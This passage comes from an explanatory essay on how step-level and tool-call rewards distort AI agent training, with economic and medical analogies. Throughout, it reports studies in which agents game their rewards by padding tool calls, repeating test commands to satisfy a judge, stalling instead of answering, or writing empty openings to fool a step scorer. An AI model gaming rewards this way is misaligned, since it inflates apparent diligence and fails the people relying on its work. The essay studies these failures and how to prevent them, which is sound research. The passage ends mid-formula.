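The proof is short when γ is 1. Over a whole attempt, the additions sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, whatever the route, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. Klassen gives successive positions on the way to the goal potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses 3. A round trip therefore lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the additions.

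A bonus per tool call fails this test, even though a search agent never returns to an earlier state. The agent's text grows with each call, so one could define Φ as *b* times the number of calls so far, and each call would raise the potential by *b*, as required. But all attempts finish in the same final state, and without discounting the theorem holds only if that state's potential is zero. An agent that had made seven calls would therefore have to lose 7*b* when it gave its answer. Real bonuses are not deducted at the end, so the agent keeps 7*b* after seven calls but only 3*b* after three, and the best policy can change.

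A bonus that is later subtracted would do no harm, but it would have no effect in any training method that looks only at the total reward for an attempt, because the total would be the same without it. It can help only if the method credits individual steps. For those methods, a more useful potential would be an estimate of the chance of success, though a reliable estimate is hard to get. A search would then earn the amount by which it improved that chance, and a worthless search would earn nothing.

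Many process rewards (rewards for intermediate steps) don't cancel out in this way. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one model to score each step of another model's mathematical solutions and used the scores as rewards. When they added up the scores, solutions with more steps could earn higher totals. In one training example, the second model scored well on the opening steps, where it only thought about the problem, and badly on the steps where it tried to solve the problem and made mistakes. Training made thinking more likely and solving less likely, until the model wrote out thoughts without an answer.

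Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the score of the worst step, so adding another good step could no longer raise the reward. Training became much more stable. They also saw a model fail in the opposite way, by producing solutions with a single step or none.

### Why a smaller bonus may not help

In the worked example, cutting the unconditional bonus from 0.05 to 0.005 would reduce the number of searches from seven to five. But with a common training method, the size of the bonus can stop mattering.

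Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task. It calculates an advantage for each one, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write as

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards differ) are calculated over the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

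Suppose the model attempts a question four times and gets it right every time, making one call in the first attempt, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth. Each correct answer earns 1, so the attempts' total rewards differ only because of the bonus.

| Calls | Reward with a bonus of 0.01 | Advantage | Reward with a bonus of 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | −1.34 | 1.1 | −1.34 |
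| 2 | 1.02 | −0.45 | 1.2 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.4 | 1.34 |

A bonus ten times larger makes both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation ten times larger, so the size of the bonus cancels out when the differences are divided by the standard deviation. In a group with two right answers, two wrong ones and no bonus, each right answer gets an advantage of 1. A bonus of one hundredth of a point can give the rollout with four calls a larger advantage than a full point gives a correct answer in that group.

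The cancellation is only approximate, because developers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and it doesn't happen when a group contains both right and wrong answers. For example, a group might have two right and two wrong answers, with one rollout of each kind making one call and the other making four. With a bonus of 0.01 per call, the correct rollout with one call gets an advantage of 0.97 and the correct rollout with four gets 1.03, so the number of calls hardly matters. With a bonus of 0.1, they get 0.67 and 1.25.

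The bonus therefore has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right, which are probably the ones where it least needs another search. An unconditional bonus also becomes the main influence on training when every rollout is wrong. More searching might help on those questions, but the bonus would reward it equally if it didn't.

Several researchers described this effect in 2026, mostly while trying to make models do less. *LEAD* (2026) derives it for a penalty on long answers, in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues prove it for penalties on searching. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) added a small reward for certain patterns in a model's reasoning. They limited it to 0.05 in either direction, while the reward for the answer was 1 or −1. They point out that when all the answers in a group agree,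 the weight on this small reward approximately cancels.

The clearest experiment is in Wang (2026), *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and gave them an additional reward for predicting what they would observe next. Completing a task earned a reward of 10, while the prediction rewards over a whole attempt totaled at most 0.1. Yet the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward, the success rate always ended at 1% or lower. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agents did as well as those trained without the prediction reward.

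Wang's reward was the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next, which resembles the safe form of shaping. But its potential depended on the agent's own predictions, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The added rewards nearly cancelled over an attempt, but this didn't help because the software normalised the rewards of individual steps rather than whole attempts. The result is good evidence for the mechanism, but the reward was for predictions rather than tool calls, and the result doesn't show how often a tool-call bonus would cause the same collapse.

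Xu and colleagues provide evidence closer to tool use. They trained a model to answer questions about images using web and image search. Without a penalty, it searched on 98.7% of questions and got 53.3% right. They then tried three kinds of search penalty, each at three strengths. Even the weakest settings cut searching to between 33% and 47% of questions, and accuracy fell to between 43.7% and 50.5%. We would expect this if small penalties acted like large ones. But the test isn't clean, because one of the three methods used a different denominator and many groups must have contained wrong answers.

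*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a mild penalty on tool use is too weak to have any effect. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the paper's derivation applies to groups with both right and wrong answers, where differences in accuracy outweigh a small penalty. The same penalty can be too strong on easy questions and too weak on harder ones, and no single weight corrects both.

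### Changing the normalisation

The simplest correction is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) identifies this change as what defines the variant Dr. GRPO. In the all-correct group, a bonus of 0.01 then gives advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, and a bonus of 0.1 gives advantages ten times as large. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) made this correction when training a small model to choose how long to reason about a mathematics problem. The model's answers became 41% shorter while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%, although several other parts of the training also changed.

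Dropping the division can help, but it also has disadvantages. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it improved results when rewards were dense and noisy and made little difference when they were sparse and reliable. In a tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained without the division learned to make correct calls as well as one trained with their own method, but did not learn the required output format.

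Their method normalises each reward separately and applies the weights afterwards. In the all-correct group, the bonus part of the advantage would still run from −1.34 to 1.34 before weighting, but a weight of 0.01 would then shrink it a hundredfold. Yan, Tong and colleagues do something similar with a reward for using fewer tools. They compare each correct rollout only with other correct ones, and leave that reward out when fewer than two rollouts are correct.

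Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which the standard deviation is zero. A filter on the total reward would keep the all-correct group in the table, because the bonus makes that group's rewards differ. Filtering on correctness alone would discard it, but that may not be enough, since Wang found that skipping the groups in which every attempt failed repaired only part of the damage.

Xu and colleagues kept the division but changed which searches they penalised. Their method compares the probability the model assigns to its final answer with and without the preceding reasoning and search results. It penalises a correct rollout only if including them made little difference to that probability. The model then searched on 79.0% of questions instead of 98.7%, and its accuracy was almost unchanged at 53.2%.

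Changing the normalisation restores the scale the developer intended, but a positive bonus still rewards unnecessary steps. Liu and colleagues also found that a model often concentrates on whichever reward is easiest to earn, regardless of how the rewards are weighted. This is a particular concern for a tool-call bonus, because making a call is much easier than finding the right answer.

### Work that nobody counts

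A bonus for one task can also reduce the effort that goes into others. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models an agent who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. If the tasks compete for the same effort, a stronger reward for the easily measured ones draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect the kinds of thinking that the tests don't measure.

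In a simple model, a doctor has a fixed number of hours, earns a fee for each hour spent on tests, and gets only personal satisfaction from explaining things to patients. The doctor shifts time to tests until another hour of explaining is worth as much to them as the fee. Raising the fee shifts more time to tests. The reverse happened in Quebec, where doctors spent longer on each service after their fees fell.

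Each attempt by a language model has a length limit, so an eighth search leaves less room for working through what the first one found. A bonus per search rewards the extra query but not careful reading of the results. The problem is smaller if the limit is generous, although irrelevant results can still distract the model.

Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly. This happens when the unmeasured task is essential and the agent will do some work without an incentive. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a reward for the answer with no bonus for calls. This reward gives some credit for careful reading, which makes a correct answer more likely.

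### How far a trained model resembles a doctor

A doctor responds to a fee by anticipating it, whereas training selects among behaviours that a model has already tried. For a trained model, the inequality at the start of this section therefore describes which behaviour tends to earn more reward, not a calculation that the model performs. The inequality describes GRPO only loosely, because GRPO rewards a rollout for doing better than the others in its group.

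A doctor can buy a scanner because of the fees they expect to earn from it, but training can't reinforce a tool call that never occurs in any rollout. A doctor can also stop ordering a scan when the fee disappears, while a trained model keeps its habit of searching after the bonus is gone. To change that habit, the developer has to retrain the model or restrict its tools.

Professional ethics restrain many doctors, and even the students in the Bonn experiment rarely took the maximum profit. In the formula, concern for the patient increases *w*, and the health economists Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire argued for mixed payment by assuming that a doctor weighs patients' benefit against profit. A model's reward formula includes no such separate concern, but the model does start with habits. Before any reinforcement learning, the models that Xu and colleagues used already searched on about 65%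 of questions. Developers can also penalise a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, as Gwak and Ritter did, but that preserves bad habits too.

Some economists think that doctors aim for a target income and provide more services when fees fall, although Clemens and Gottlieb found the opposite in Medicare. A model has no target level of reward, so the bonus keeps reinforcing extra actions until all the rollouts receive the same amount of it, for instance because they all reach a cap on the number of calls.

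A doctor also needs a patient who agrees to the scan. Insured patients agree more easily because they pay little of the cost. A search agent doesn't have to persuade anyone, because software runs whatever call the model writes. In both cases, whoever decides on the step can leave most of its cost to someone else.

Only the conclusions that follow from the formula itself hold despite these differences. If the reward for a step outweighs what the agent loses by taking it, the agent will tend to take too many such steps, and most of the extra ones will have little or no benefit. This is true whether the agent calculates or is shaped by selection, provided that training is long and varied enough for the extra steps to come up. The argument about uncounted work holds wherever the tasks compete for time or text.

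The size of doctors' response to fees can't be used to predict how strongly an AI agent will respond to rewards. Under GRPO, even a tenfold rise in a bonus may change nothing. But a trained agent could also respond more strongly than doctors do, because ethics, target incomes and patients' consent can't be relied on to limit its response. Researchers therefore have to measure the response in agents, and several have counted how the number of tool calls changes when those calls are rewarded.

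## What do AI agents do when tool calls and checks earn reward?

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to answer chemistry questions that take several tools in a row. To find a compound's molecular weight, for instance, the agent looks up the compound's number in a database and passes that number to a second tool, which returns the weight. Each question came with a reference list of two to six calls that solve it, with an average of 3.15.

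One version of the reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right tool and the right inputs. This reward did not penalize extra calls or depend on the final answer. The researchers also trained the model with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's own calls that were among the reference calls. They trained both versions with GRPO for 100 steps and tested them on the same 200 questions.

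| | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question (3.15 needed) | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls to a tool already used on that question | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Attempts that ended without an answer | 97% | 0% |
| Share of needed tools called (recall) | 98% | 90% |
| Share of calls that were needed (precision) | 20% | 94% |

Under the recall reward, the agent made nearly six times as many calls as it needed and almost never answered the question. The extra calls did little even for recall. The agent made 15 more calls per question than under the F1 reward, but recall was only about 8 percentage points higher, which is roughly one more needed call every four questions. It therefore made nearly 60 extra calls for each additional needed one.

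The way the two rewards are calculated explains most of this. If an agent has made *n* calls, of which *m* match a reference list of *g* calls, then F1 = 2*m*/(*n* + *g*). One more call raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is greater than *m*/(*n* + *g*), which is half the current F1. For example, an agent with two matches out of three calls, on a question that needs three, has an F1 of 0.67, so a fourth call is worth making only if it has more than a one in three chance of matching. Under recall, any call that might match is worth making.

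The lack of a penalty for extra calls also explains the missing answers, because answering ended the attempt and any chance of another match. Neither reward gave credit for answering, yet the agent trained on F1 always answered, because further calls would have lowered its score and answering was the way to stop. Dariani and colleagues tried two more rewards that included precision, one of which also gave credit for reporting the tools' results in the answer. Agents trained on either one made about 3.1 calls per question and answered every question.

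The untrained model's precision and recall were almost equal (85% and 86%), which implies that it made about as many calls as the questions needed, so the recall reward created the excess. But overuse can have other causes. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 37% and a recall of 85%, so it made more than twice as many calls as necessary. Training on F1 raised both figures to about 95%.

A "repeat" means a second call to the same tool, possibly with different inputs, so some repeats may have been new guesses. The agent averaged 18.33 calls despite a limit of 16 turns. Dariani and colleagues don't explain this, though the model may have made several calls in one turn. Nearly every attempt reached the limit, so a higher limit might well have led to more calls.

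### A judge for every turn

A more careful design rewards only the steps a judge considers useful. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tried this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* with an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks made from 43 films and their released trailers, and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

The tasks followed the work of a human editor. In Content Selection the agent chose shots, in Narrative Sequencing it put them in order, and in Rough Cut it decided where each shot should start and end. In Fine Cut, the longest type, it added dialogue, music and transitions and produced the finished video. The agent had a command line and eight tools, including ones for viewing frames and measuring sound. It could take at most 100 turns, each a single model response that could contain several tool calls.

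The outcome-only reward depended on the finished edit. A program, a language model or both compared the edit with the real trailer or judged it on its merits. With the process reward, a different language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also scored every turn. A turn earned +1 for relevant new information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine operations, and −1 for errors or persistent repetition. One agent received this reward at a fixed weight for all 50 training updates. For another, the weight stayed the same until update 20, fell to zero by update 30, and remained there.

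| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process reward | Fading process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Average score, all tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Score on Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
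| Score on Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |

The agent with the fixed process reward made more than three times as many calls as the one trained on outcomes alone. It reached a limit in 44% of attempts, often while still gathering evidence and before committing to a result, and a missing result scored zero. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome score fell. By the end, it scored well below the untrained model on Content Selection.

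The judge did encourage some good habits. The share of attempts in which the agent never looked at a picture fell from 4.6% under outcome-only reward to 0.3% with the judge. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such habits helped early in training, but that the agent later overused them until they used up its budget.

The scoring rules may have contributed to this. The judge was supposed to penalise work that was already done, and also repetition, but only if the agent ran the same literal command and got the same output three turns in a row. An agent that looked at a slightly different frame each time avoided the repetition penalty. Finishing also earned little, because writing a valid output file scored 0 unless it came with some other progress. The training method compared each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn, so a 0 counted against the agent whenever the other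 attempts were still earning points for finding things out. This explanation fits an agent that keeps looking without delivering a result, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

Yet the fixed process reward beat the outcome-only reward on Fine Cut, by 0.239 to 0.201. Outcome-only training gives every turn equal credit, which works badly when good and bad turns are mixed. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns in Fine Cut as good and 36% as bad, compared with 55% and 9% in Content Selection. Scoring each turn could therefore help more in Fine Cut. It also had less room to do harm by adding turns, because the untrained model already took 87 turns on these tasks and the limit was 100. In the three shorter task types, the fixed reward raised the average from 32–38 turns under outcome-only training to 70–85.

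The fading reward produced the best overall score, but 20 updates after the process reward had ended, the agent still made almost twice as many calls as the outcome-only agent, as one would expect if a trained model keeps its habits after a reward ends. Whether the extra work was worthwhile depended on the task. In Fine Cut, the average number of turns rose from 65 to 76 and the score improved by nearly half. In Rough Cut, the average rose from 38 turns to 54 but the score fell from 0.356 to 0.348, so most of the extra turns seem to have been unnecessary.

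Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck could explain part of the gap between 0.413 and 0.447, though it is much less likely to explain the rise in cut-off attempts from 0.3% to 44.1%. They also saw the fixed-reward version deteriorate before they chose when to fade the reward, so developers working on other tasks would probably have to find their own schedule.

### Repeated tests and needless rotations

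Software agents can also earn reward for unnecessary steps, because running a test looks like diligence. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained agents to fix bugs and rewarded them for completing each stage of a plan as well as for the final repair. Programs checked some of the conditions for completing a stage, and a language model judged the rest. In the paper's example, a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retry, and an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything.

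The researchers also measured this behaviour beyond that illustrative example. Their full method penalises actions such as repeating a command consecutively or running one that does nothing. They trained Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 training steps with this penalty and 30 without it. Repeated commands became 66.8% more common than in the untrained model when there was no penalty, and almost disappeared when there was one. The unpenalised agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the penalised one, but solved only 49.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, while the penalised agent solved 56.0%. The unpenalised agent filled up its working text by printing pointless text, rereading the same material and running placeholder commands.

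The damage was milder than in the chemistry and video experiments. Even the unpenalised agent did better than the untrained model, which solved 44.0%. One likely reason is that the reward for completing a stage had at most half the weight of the reward for a correct repair. The stage reward also applied only to problems that the agent had solved in none of its attempts or in at least 75% of them, and the rest of the training rewarded only outcomes.

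*Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger form of overuse. Its models answer questions about images that may be sideways, upside down or mirrored, or that contain tiny text, and they write code to rotate, flip or crop the image first. Each training image had a hidden label listing the tools it required. The first correct use of each required tool earned part of a reward, and the parts added up to 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer. For cropping, the reward was higher the closer the model's best crop came to the right region.

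During training, agents tried to rotate images that were already the right way up. Some tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, even if the first had solved the problem, and some went on adjusting a crop long after they had the answer. In the one case Guo and colleagues print, the agent correctly rotated an image by 90 degrees, then spoiled it with more orientation tools and got the question wrong. The explanation for the chemistry agent applies here too. The agent couldn't see which tool the label listed, so every tool it hadn't tried had some chance of earning reward, and trying it carried no penalty.

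Guo and colleagues don't report how often these needless steps occurred. They did measure accuracy after adding penalties for using more than one turn beyond the required number, rotating an image that needed no tools, and reaching a right answer from a crop that had missed the relevant region. They then retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward removed. The V* benchmark tests whether a model can zoom in on detail, while every image in MVToolBench needs both a change of orientation and a crop.

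| Training | Score on V* | Score on MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.6 | 18.1 |
| Tool rewards with penalties | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| Tool rewards without penalties | 71.2 | 55.9 |
| Penalties without tool rewards | 78.5 | 50.7 |

On MVToolBench, even unpenalised tool rewards were better than none. On V*, the model scored 7 points lower with them than with no tool rewards, and lower than it had before training. This pattern makes sense if rewarding tool use helps on tasks that require tools and hurts on tasks where they matter less. Guo and colleagues note that cropping usually adds only 2% to 5% to accuracy on tests of this kind. But without counts of tool calls, we can't be sure that needless steps caused the lower score on V*.

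### Padding without tools

The same thing happens when the rewarded steps are only text. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise two answers and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily be right for bad reasons. The researchers estimate that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed criticism, even from leading models. So they also rewarded criticism that resembled what human reviewers had written.

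The designers first rewarded recall, the share of the human reviewers' points that the model also made. The models learned to write far too many criticisms, and their results on standard tests got worse even as their training reward went up. The designers reported this without giving figures.

Recall was an accurate measure for criticisms from models that had never been rewarded for it, but it stopped being accurate once training rewarded whatever raised it. Before that training, the researchers had labelled 49 criticisms as sound or unsound. With the strongest grading model, recall against all the human points matched those labels 94% of the time, compared with 86% for F1.

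Changing to F1 helped only for a while. With longer training, the models repeated identical criticisms, wrote very long responses and made worse choices, while their reward for criticism kept rising. The chemistry agent trained on F1 did not have this problem. A program counted each of its surplus calls as an error, whereas the criticisms were compared by a language model, which presumably gave credit for repeats. F1's precision term penalises repetition only when the scorer recognises the duplicates. Wang, Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grading model to look for repetition first.

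Better measurements come from mathematical reasoning, where Cheng and colleagues had one model score each step of another's solutions. Adding up the scores made training collapse after 25 training steps. By step 80, the trained model's average on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Using the lowest score instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps, and the average reached 49.3%.

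Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score 0.5 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.4. With summed scores, each step is credited with the total from that step onwards, so the four steps get 1.1, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. This is why training favoured planning over solving, even in solutions that failed. With the minimum, all four steps get −0.4, because every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and any later steps get nothing.

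The minimum still lets a model cheat by writing nothing that could be wrong. After 270 training steps, the reward from the scoring model was rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The scoring model rated each step without access to the steps that followed, so it gave these openings high scores. Cheng and colleagues got more stable training and a higher average, 53.3%, by also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

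A small change in the formula could also reduce the number of steps to one. In one version, Cheng and colleagues used the other attempts' average step score as a baseline and subtracted it once for every step. If two solutions each have a total score of 0.6 and the average is 0.1, a one-step solution keeps 0.5 and a six-step solution keeps nothing. The model learned to put everything into a single enormous step, which reduced the number of steps but not the amount of writing. Counting tokens instead of steps in the baseline avoided the problem.

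*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports padding with two other step-scoring models. When the researchers used these models to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without checking its final answers, its rewards rose quickly while its outputs became long and almost entirely repetitive, and its accuracy fell.

To fix this, they tied each step's reward to the final result. A scoring model estimates *h*, the chance that a step is the first to go wrong, given that all the earlier ones were right. The reward for the step is log(1 − *h*), so a step that is certainly right earns 0, and one with a 10% chance of being wrong earns about −0.105. The total always equals the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. Padding can't raise it, because no step can earn a positive reward.

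This is the safe form of reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described, with that logarithm as the potential. Training remained stable, and the model scored 77.8% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% with the other two step-scoring models and 76.2% with a reward for correct final answers alone. Phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent relative to the length of the text, although a reward that is never positive might be expected to discourage checking.

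### The conditions for padding

Agents repeated or padded their work in all of these settings, and in the chemistry and video experiments they also often failed to finish. The chemistry, video and software studies counted the excess steps, and Zhang and colleagues measured length and repetition. The evidence for the needless rotations and surplus criticisms comes from the designers' own observations. Their accounts are believable because they had to change their own rewards as a result, but they didn't report how often these behaviors occurred.

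The best-supported condition for surplus steps is that they carry no penalty. The chemistry and software researchers each changed the penalty while keeping the model and tasks the same, and in both cases the surplus almost disappeared. Rewarding steps was not enough on its own to cause the surplus, since the chemistry agent trained on F1 was also rewarded for its calls and made about the right number.

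A judge that assesses usefulness can replace an explicit penalty for steps only if it detects steps that add nothing to earlier ones. The video judge used too narrow a definition of repetition, and the grader of criticisms apparently didn't check for it until the researchers instructed it to. Detecting repetition is harder than counting calls because a third look at the same scene may be sensible in isolation, so the judge has to track all the information the agent already has.

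Agents fail to finish when continuing earns more reward than stopping. A limit on turns then helps little, because the agent keeps working until it is cut off, without finishing the task. The mathematics models that wrote one step or none had the opposite incentive, because under their reward formulas further steps could lower their reward. Both kinds of failure came from small details, such as a missing precision term or a baseline that counted steps.

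Some of these agents responded much more strongly than doctors did. Fees raised the trainee doctors' visits by about 22%, and new scanner owners ordered 67% more MRI scans. The chemistry agent made six times as many calls under recall as under F1, and the video agent made three times as many with a fixed process reward as without one. The software agent's 18.7% is closer to the medical figures. The comparison is rough because a visit and a database query are very different, but several of these agents in effect collected reward for the same step over and over, which no doctor could do with a visit.

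### Larger models

The measured cases involve models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some of the same studies include larger models, but usually with safeguards. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, and Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained one with 27 billion. Both models improved, but both were penalized for needless steps throughout, so the results don't show how the models would have behaved without the penalties. Wang, Wang and colleagues also worked with a 32-billion-parameter model, but they don't say which of their models padded its criticisms.

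Cheng and colleagues come closest to comparing model sizes. When step scores were the only reward, both their 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models eventually exploited them in every experiment. That range is too narrow for us to infer much about models many times larger.

A larger model could help or hurt, depending on the reward. Under the recall reward, a more capable chemistry agent would know which calls it needed, so it would have less reason to guess. Once it had made those calls, further ones would earn nothing, but it would have no reason to stop making them. With a judge, a more capable agent might do more harm because it would probably be better at producing steps that look useful. A stronger judge wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The video agent was a 9-billion-parameter model judged by a recent commercial one, and the judge's scores still rose as the agent's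 work got worse.

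## How can an unnecessary step be recognised, and what harm does it do?

The chemistry researchers could count unnecessary calls because each question came with a list of the calls that solve it. Most tasks have no such list, and even a complete record of what a doctor or an agent did can't show what would have happened without a particular step. Medical researchers instead use general rules about which patients a test is likely to help. Developers of AI agents can often check more directly by running the same task again without the step.

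### Counting low-value care from insurance claims

An insurance claim records the service billed and the patient's diagnosis. To measure low-value care, researchers pick services that guidelines advise against for certain patients, turn the advice into rules about billing and diagnosis codes, and count the claims that match. MedPAC (2017) used 31 such rules. Their sources included Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies name tests that doctors should question, and the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on screening.

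Each rule has a broad and a narrow version. In MedPAC's example, the broad version counts every CT or MRI scan of the head for an uncomplicated headache. The narrow version leaves out patients whose claim also lists a diagnosis that may justify the scan, such as epilepsy or cancer. The broad version catches more unnecessary scans but also wrongly counts more justified ones.

Estimates of Medicare's spending on low-value care differ about threefold depending on how broadly such care is defined. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) summarises MedPAC's figures for 2023, which were $2 billion by the narrow definitions and $5.9 billion by the broad ones. About 37% of patients received at least one low-value service that year, apparently by the broad definitions. The share was also 37% in 2014, or 23% by the narrow definitions, so low-value care doesn't seem to have become much rarer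 in a decade.

The total also depends on how many services are counted. *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare* (Kim and Fendrick, 2025) examined 47 services with strict definitions. For example, it counted a prostate cancer blood test in a man of 70 or over as low-value only if he had no earlier abnormal result and no personal or family history of the disease. It still put spending on these services at $3.6 billion a year for 2018 to 2020, plus $800 million that patients paid themselves. This is higher than MedPAC's narrow total partly because the list was longer, and partly because the estimate was scaled up to everyone in Medicare, including people in its private plans. Five screening tests that the Task Force recommends against made up $2.6 billion of the combined $4.4 billion. *A quality improvement program in Virginia reduced low-value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026)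 cites estimates of $100 billion to $225 billion a year for the whole United States.

Rates of low-value care are hard to compare when studies use different lists of services. NEJM Journal Watch reports 20 low-value services per 100 patients in the Veterans Affairs health system, compared with 34 to 72 per 100 in Medicare in 2014. The way the veterans' system pays its doctors may not explain the difference, because its patients were younger, its study used a different list, and that study began in April 2020, early in the pandemic.

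Another measure is how often a service is low-value when doctors provide it. *Increased spending on low-value care during the COVID-19 pandemic in Virginia* covers more than 40 million claims for a selected group of outpatient services. By its definitions, 23% of them were low-value in 2019 and 26% in 2021.

Rules applied to claims misclassify cases because claims leave out much of what the doctor knew. A doctor may order a head scan because of something worrying in the physical examination, and mention it in the notes but not on the claim. The broad rule then counts a justified scan as low-value. Conversely, a cancer diagnosis removes a scan from the narrow count even if the scan had nothing to do with the cancer. Clinicians may also change their coding if payment depends on it. Kim and Fendrick warn that a head scan for fainting could reappear in the claims as a scan for a fall. The reward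 for AI-written criticisms had the same weakness, because recall stopped being an accurate measure once training rewarded it.

We can partly check these rules by seeing whether patients suffer when doctors provide fewer of the services. Levin-Scherz describes a programme in which six Virginia health systems gave their clinicians training and claims-based scorecards. The share of patients who received any of nine low-value services fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 10.4%, relative to 12 comparison systems, and adverse events did not increase. We would expect this if the services were unnecessary, although a modest harm might go undetected with such a small reduction.

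### When one test leads to another

A harmless finding on one test can set off further tests that together cost far more than the first. Doctors call this a cascade. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* gives the example of an odd-looking electrocardiogram that leads to an exercise test and then to cardiac catheterisation (threading a tube into the heart), which finds no disease. Each later step may be reasonable given the result before it, so reviewing services one at a time can miss most of the waste. Most of the 991 American internists surveyed had seen cascades that led to nothing clinically important but harmed patients.

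Kim, Daly and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening*, found that among people in Medicare's private plans, every dollar spent on low-value prostate blood tests led to a cascade of related care costing another $6. In the inequality *V*·Δp > *k*, the cost *k* of such a test is then $7 for every dollar spent on the test itself. Some of the $6 may have bought something useful, since a cascade occasionally reveals a treatable cancer. But the totals from MedPAC and from Kim and Fendrick leave out cascades, so they probably understate what low-value care costs.

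### Comparing answers before and after a call

A doctor cannot observe how the same patient would do both with and without a scan. Clinical trials compare groups of patients instead, but they measure the average effect rather than the effect on each person. With an AI agent, developers can copy an attempt just before a tool call and continue it both with and without the call. A single comparison can mislead because models respond with some randomness and live search results change, but developers can repeat it as often as their budget allows.

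Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, built a comparison of this kind into the training of agents that write code to crop or enlarge parts of an image. Just before the code runs, the software inserts text that ends the model's reasoning and makes it answer immediately. It does the same after the last tool call and the reasoning that follows. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The value of using the tool is

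Δ = score after − score before

Δ is 2 when the call changes a wrong answer to a right one, and −2 when it does the reverse. If Δ is zero, either the model was already right and the call was redundant, or it was wrong both times and the call failed. The training method gives a redundant call no credit for the right answer. It also doesn't penalise a failed call for the wrong answer, so that the agent isn't discouraged from trying tools on hard questions.

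Rewarding the difference between the two scores worked better than rewarding their sum. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum, average accuracy on five tests was 67.5%, compared with 72.0% for the difference. With the sum, a model could gain by writing its answer early in its reasoning, where both probes would detect it. The difference also has a possible loophole. It is largest when the first answer is wrong, so a model could gain by putting off the work until after the call, although this reward had a weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer.

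When there are several calls, the comparison can't measure the effect of each one, because the second probe comes after the last call. It also credits the tool with the effect of the thinking that follows the call, even if the cropped image contributed nothing.

### Measuring the value of each call

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define a value for every individual call. The marginal tool utility of call *i* is

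Δ*ᵢ* = P(success | calls 1 to *i*) − P(success | calls 1 to *i* − 1)

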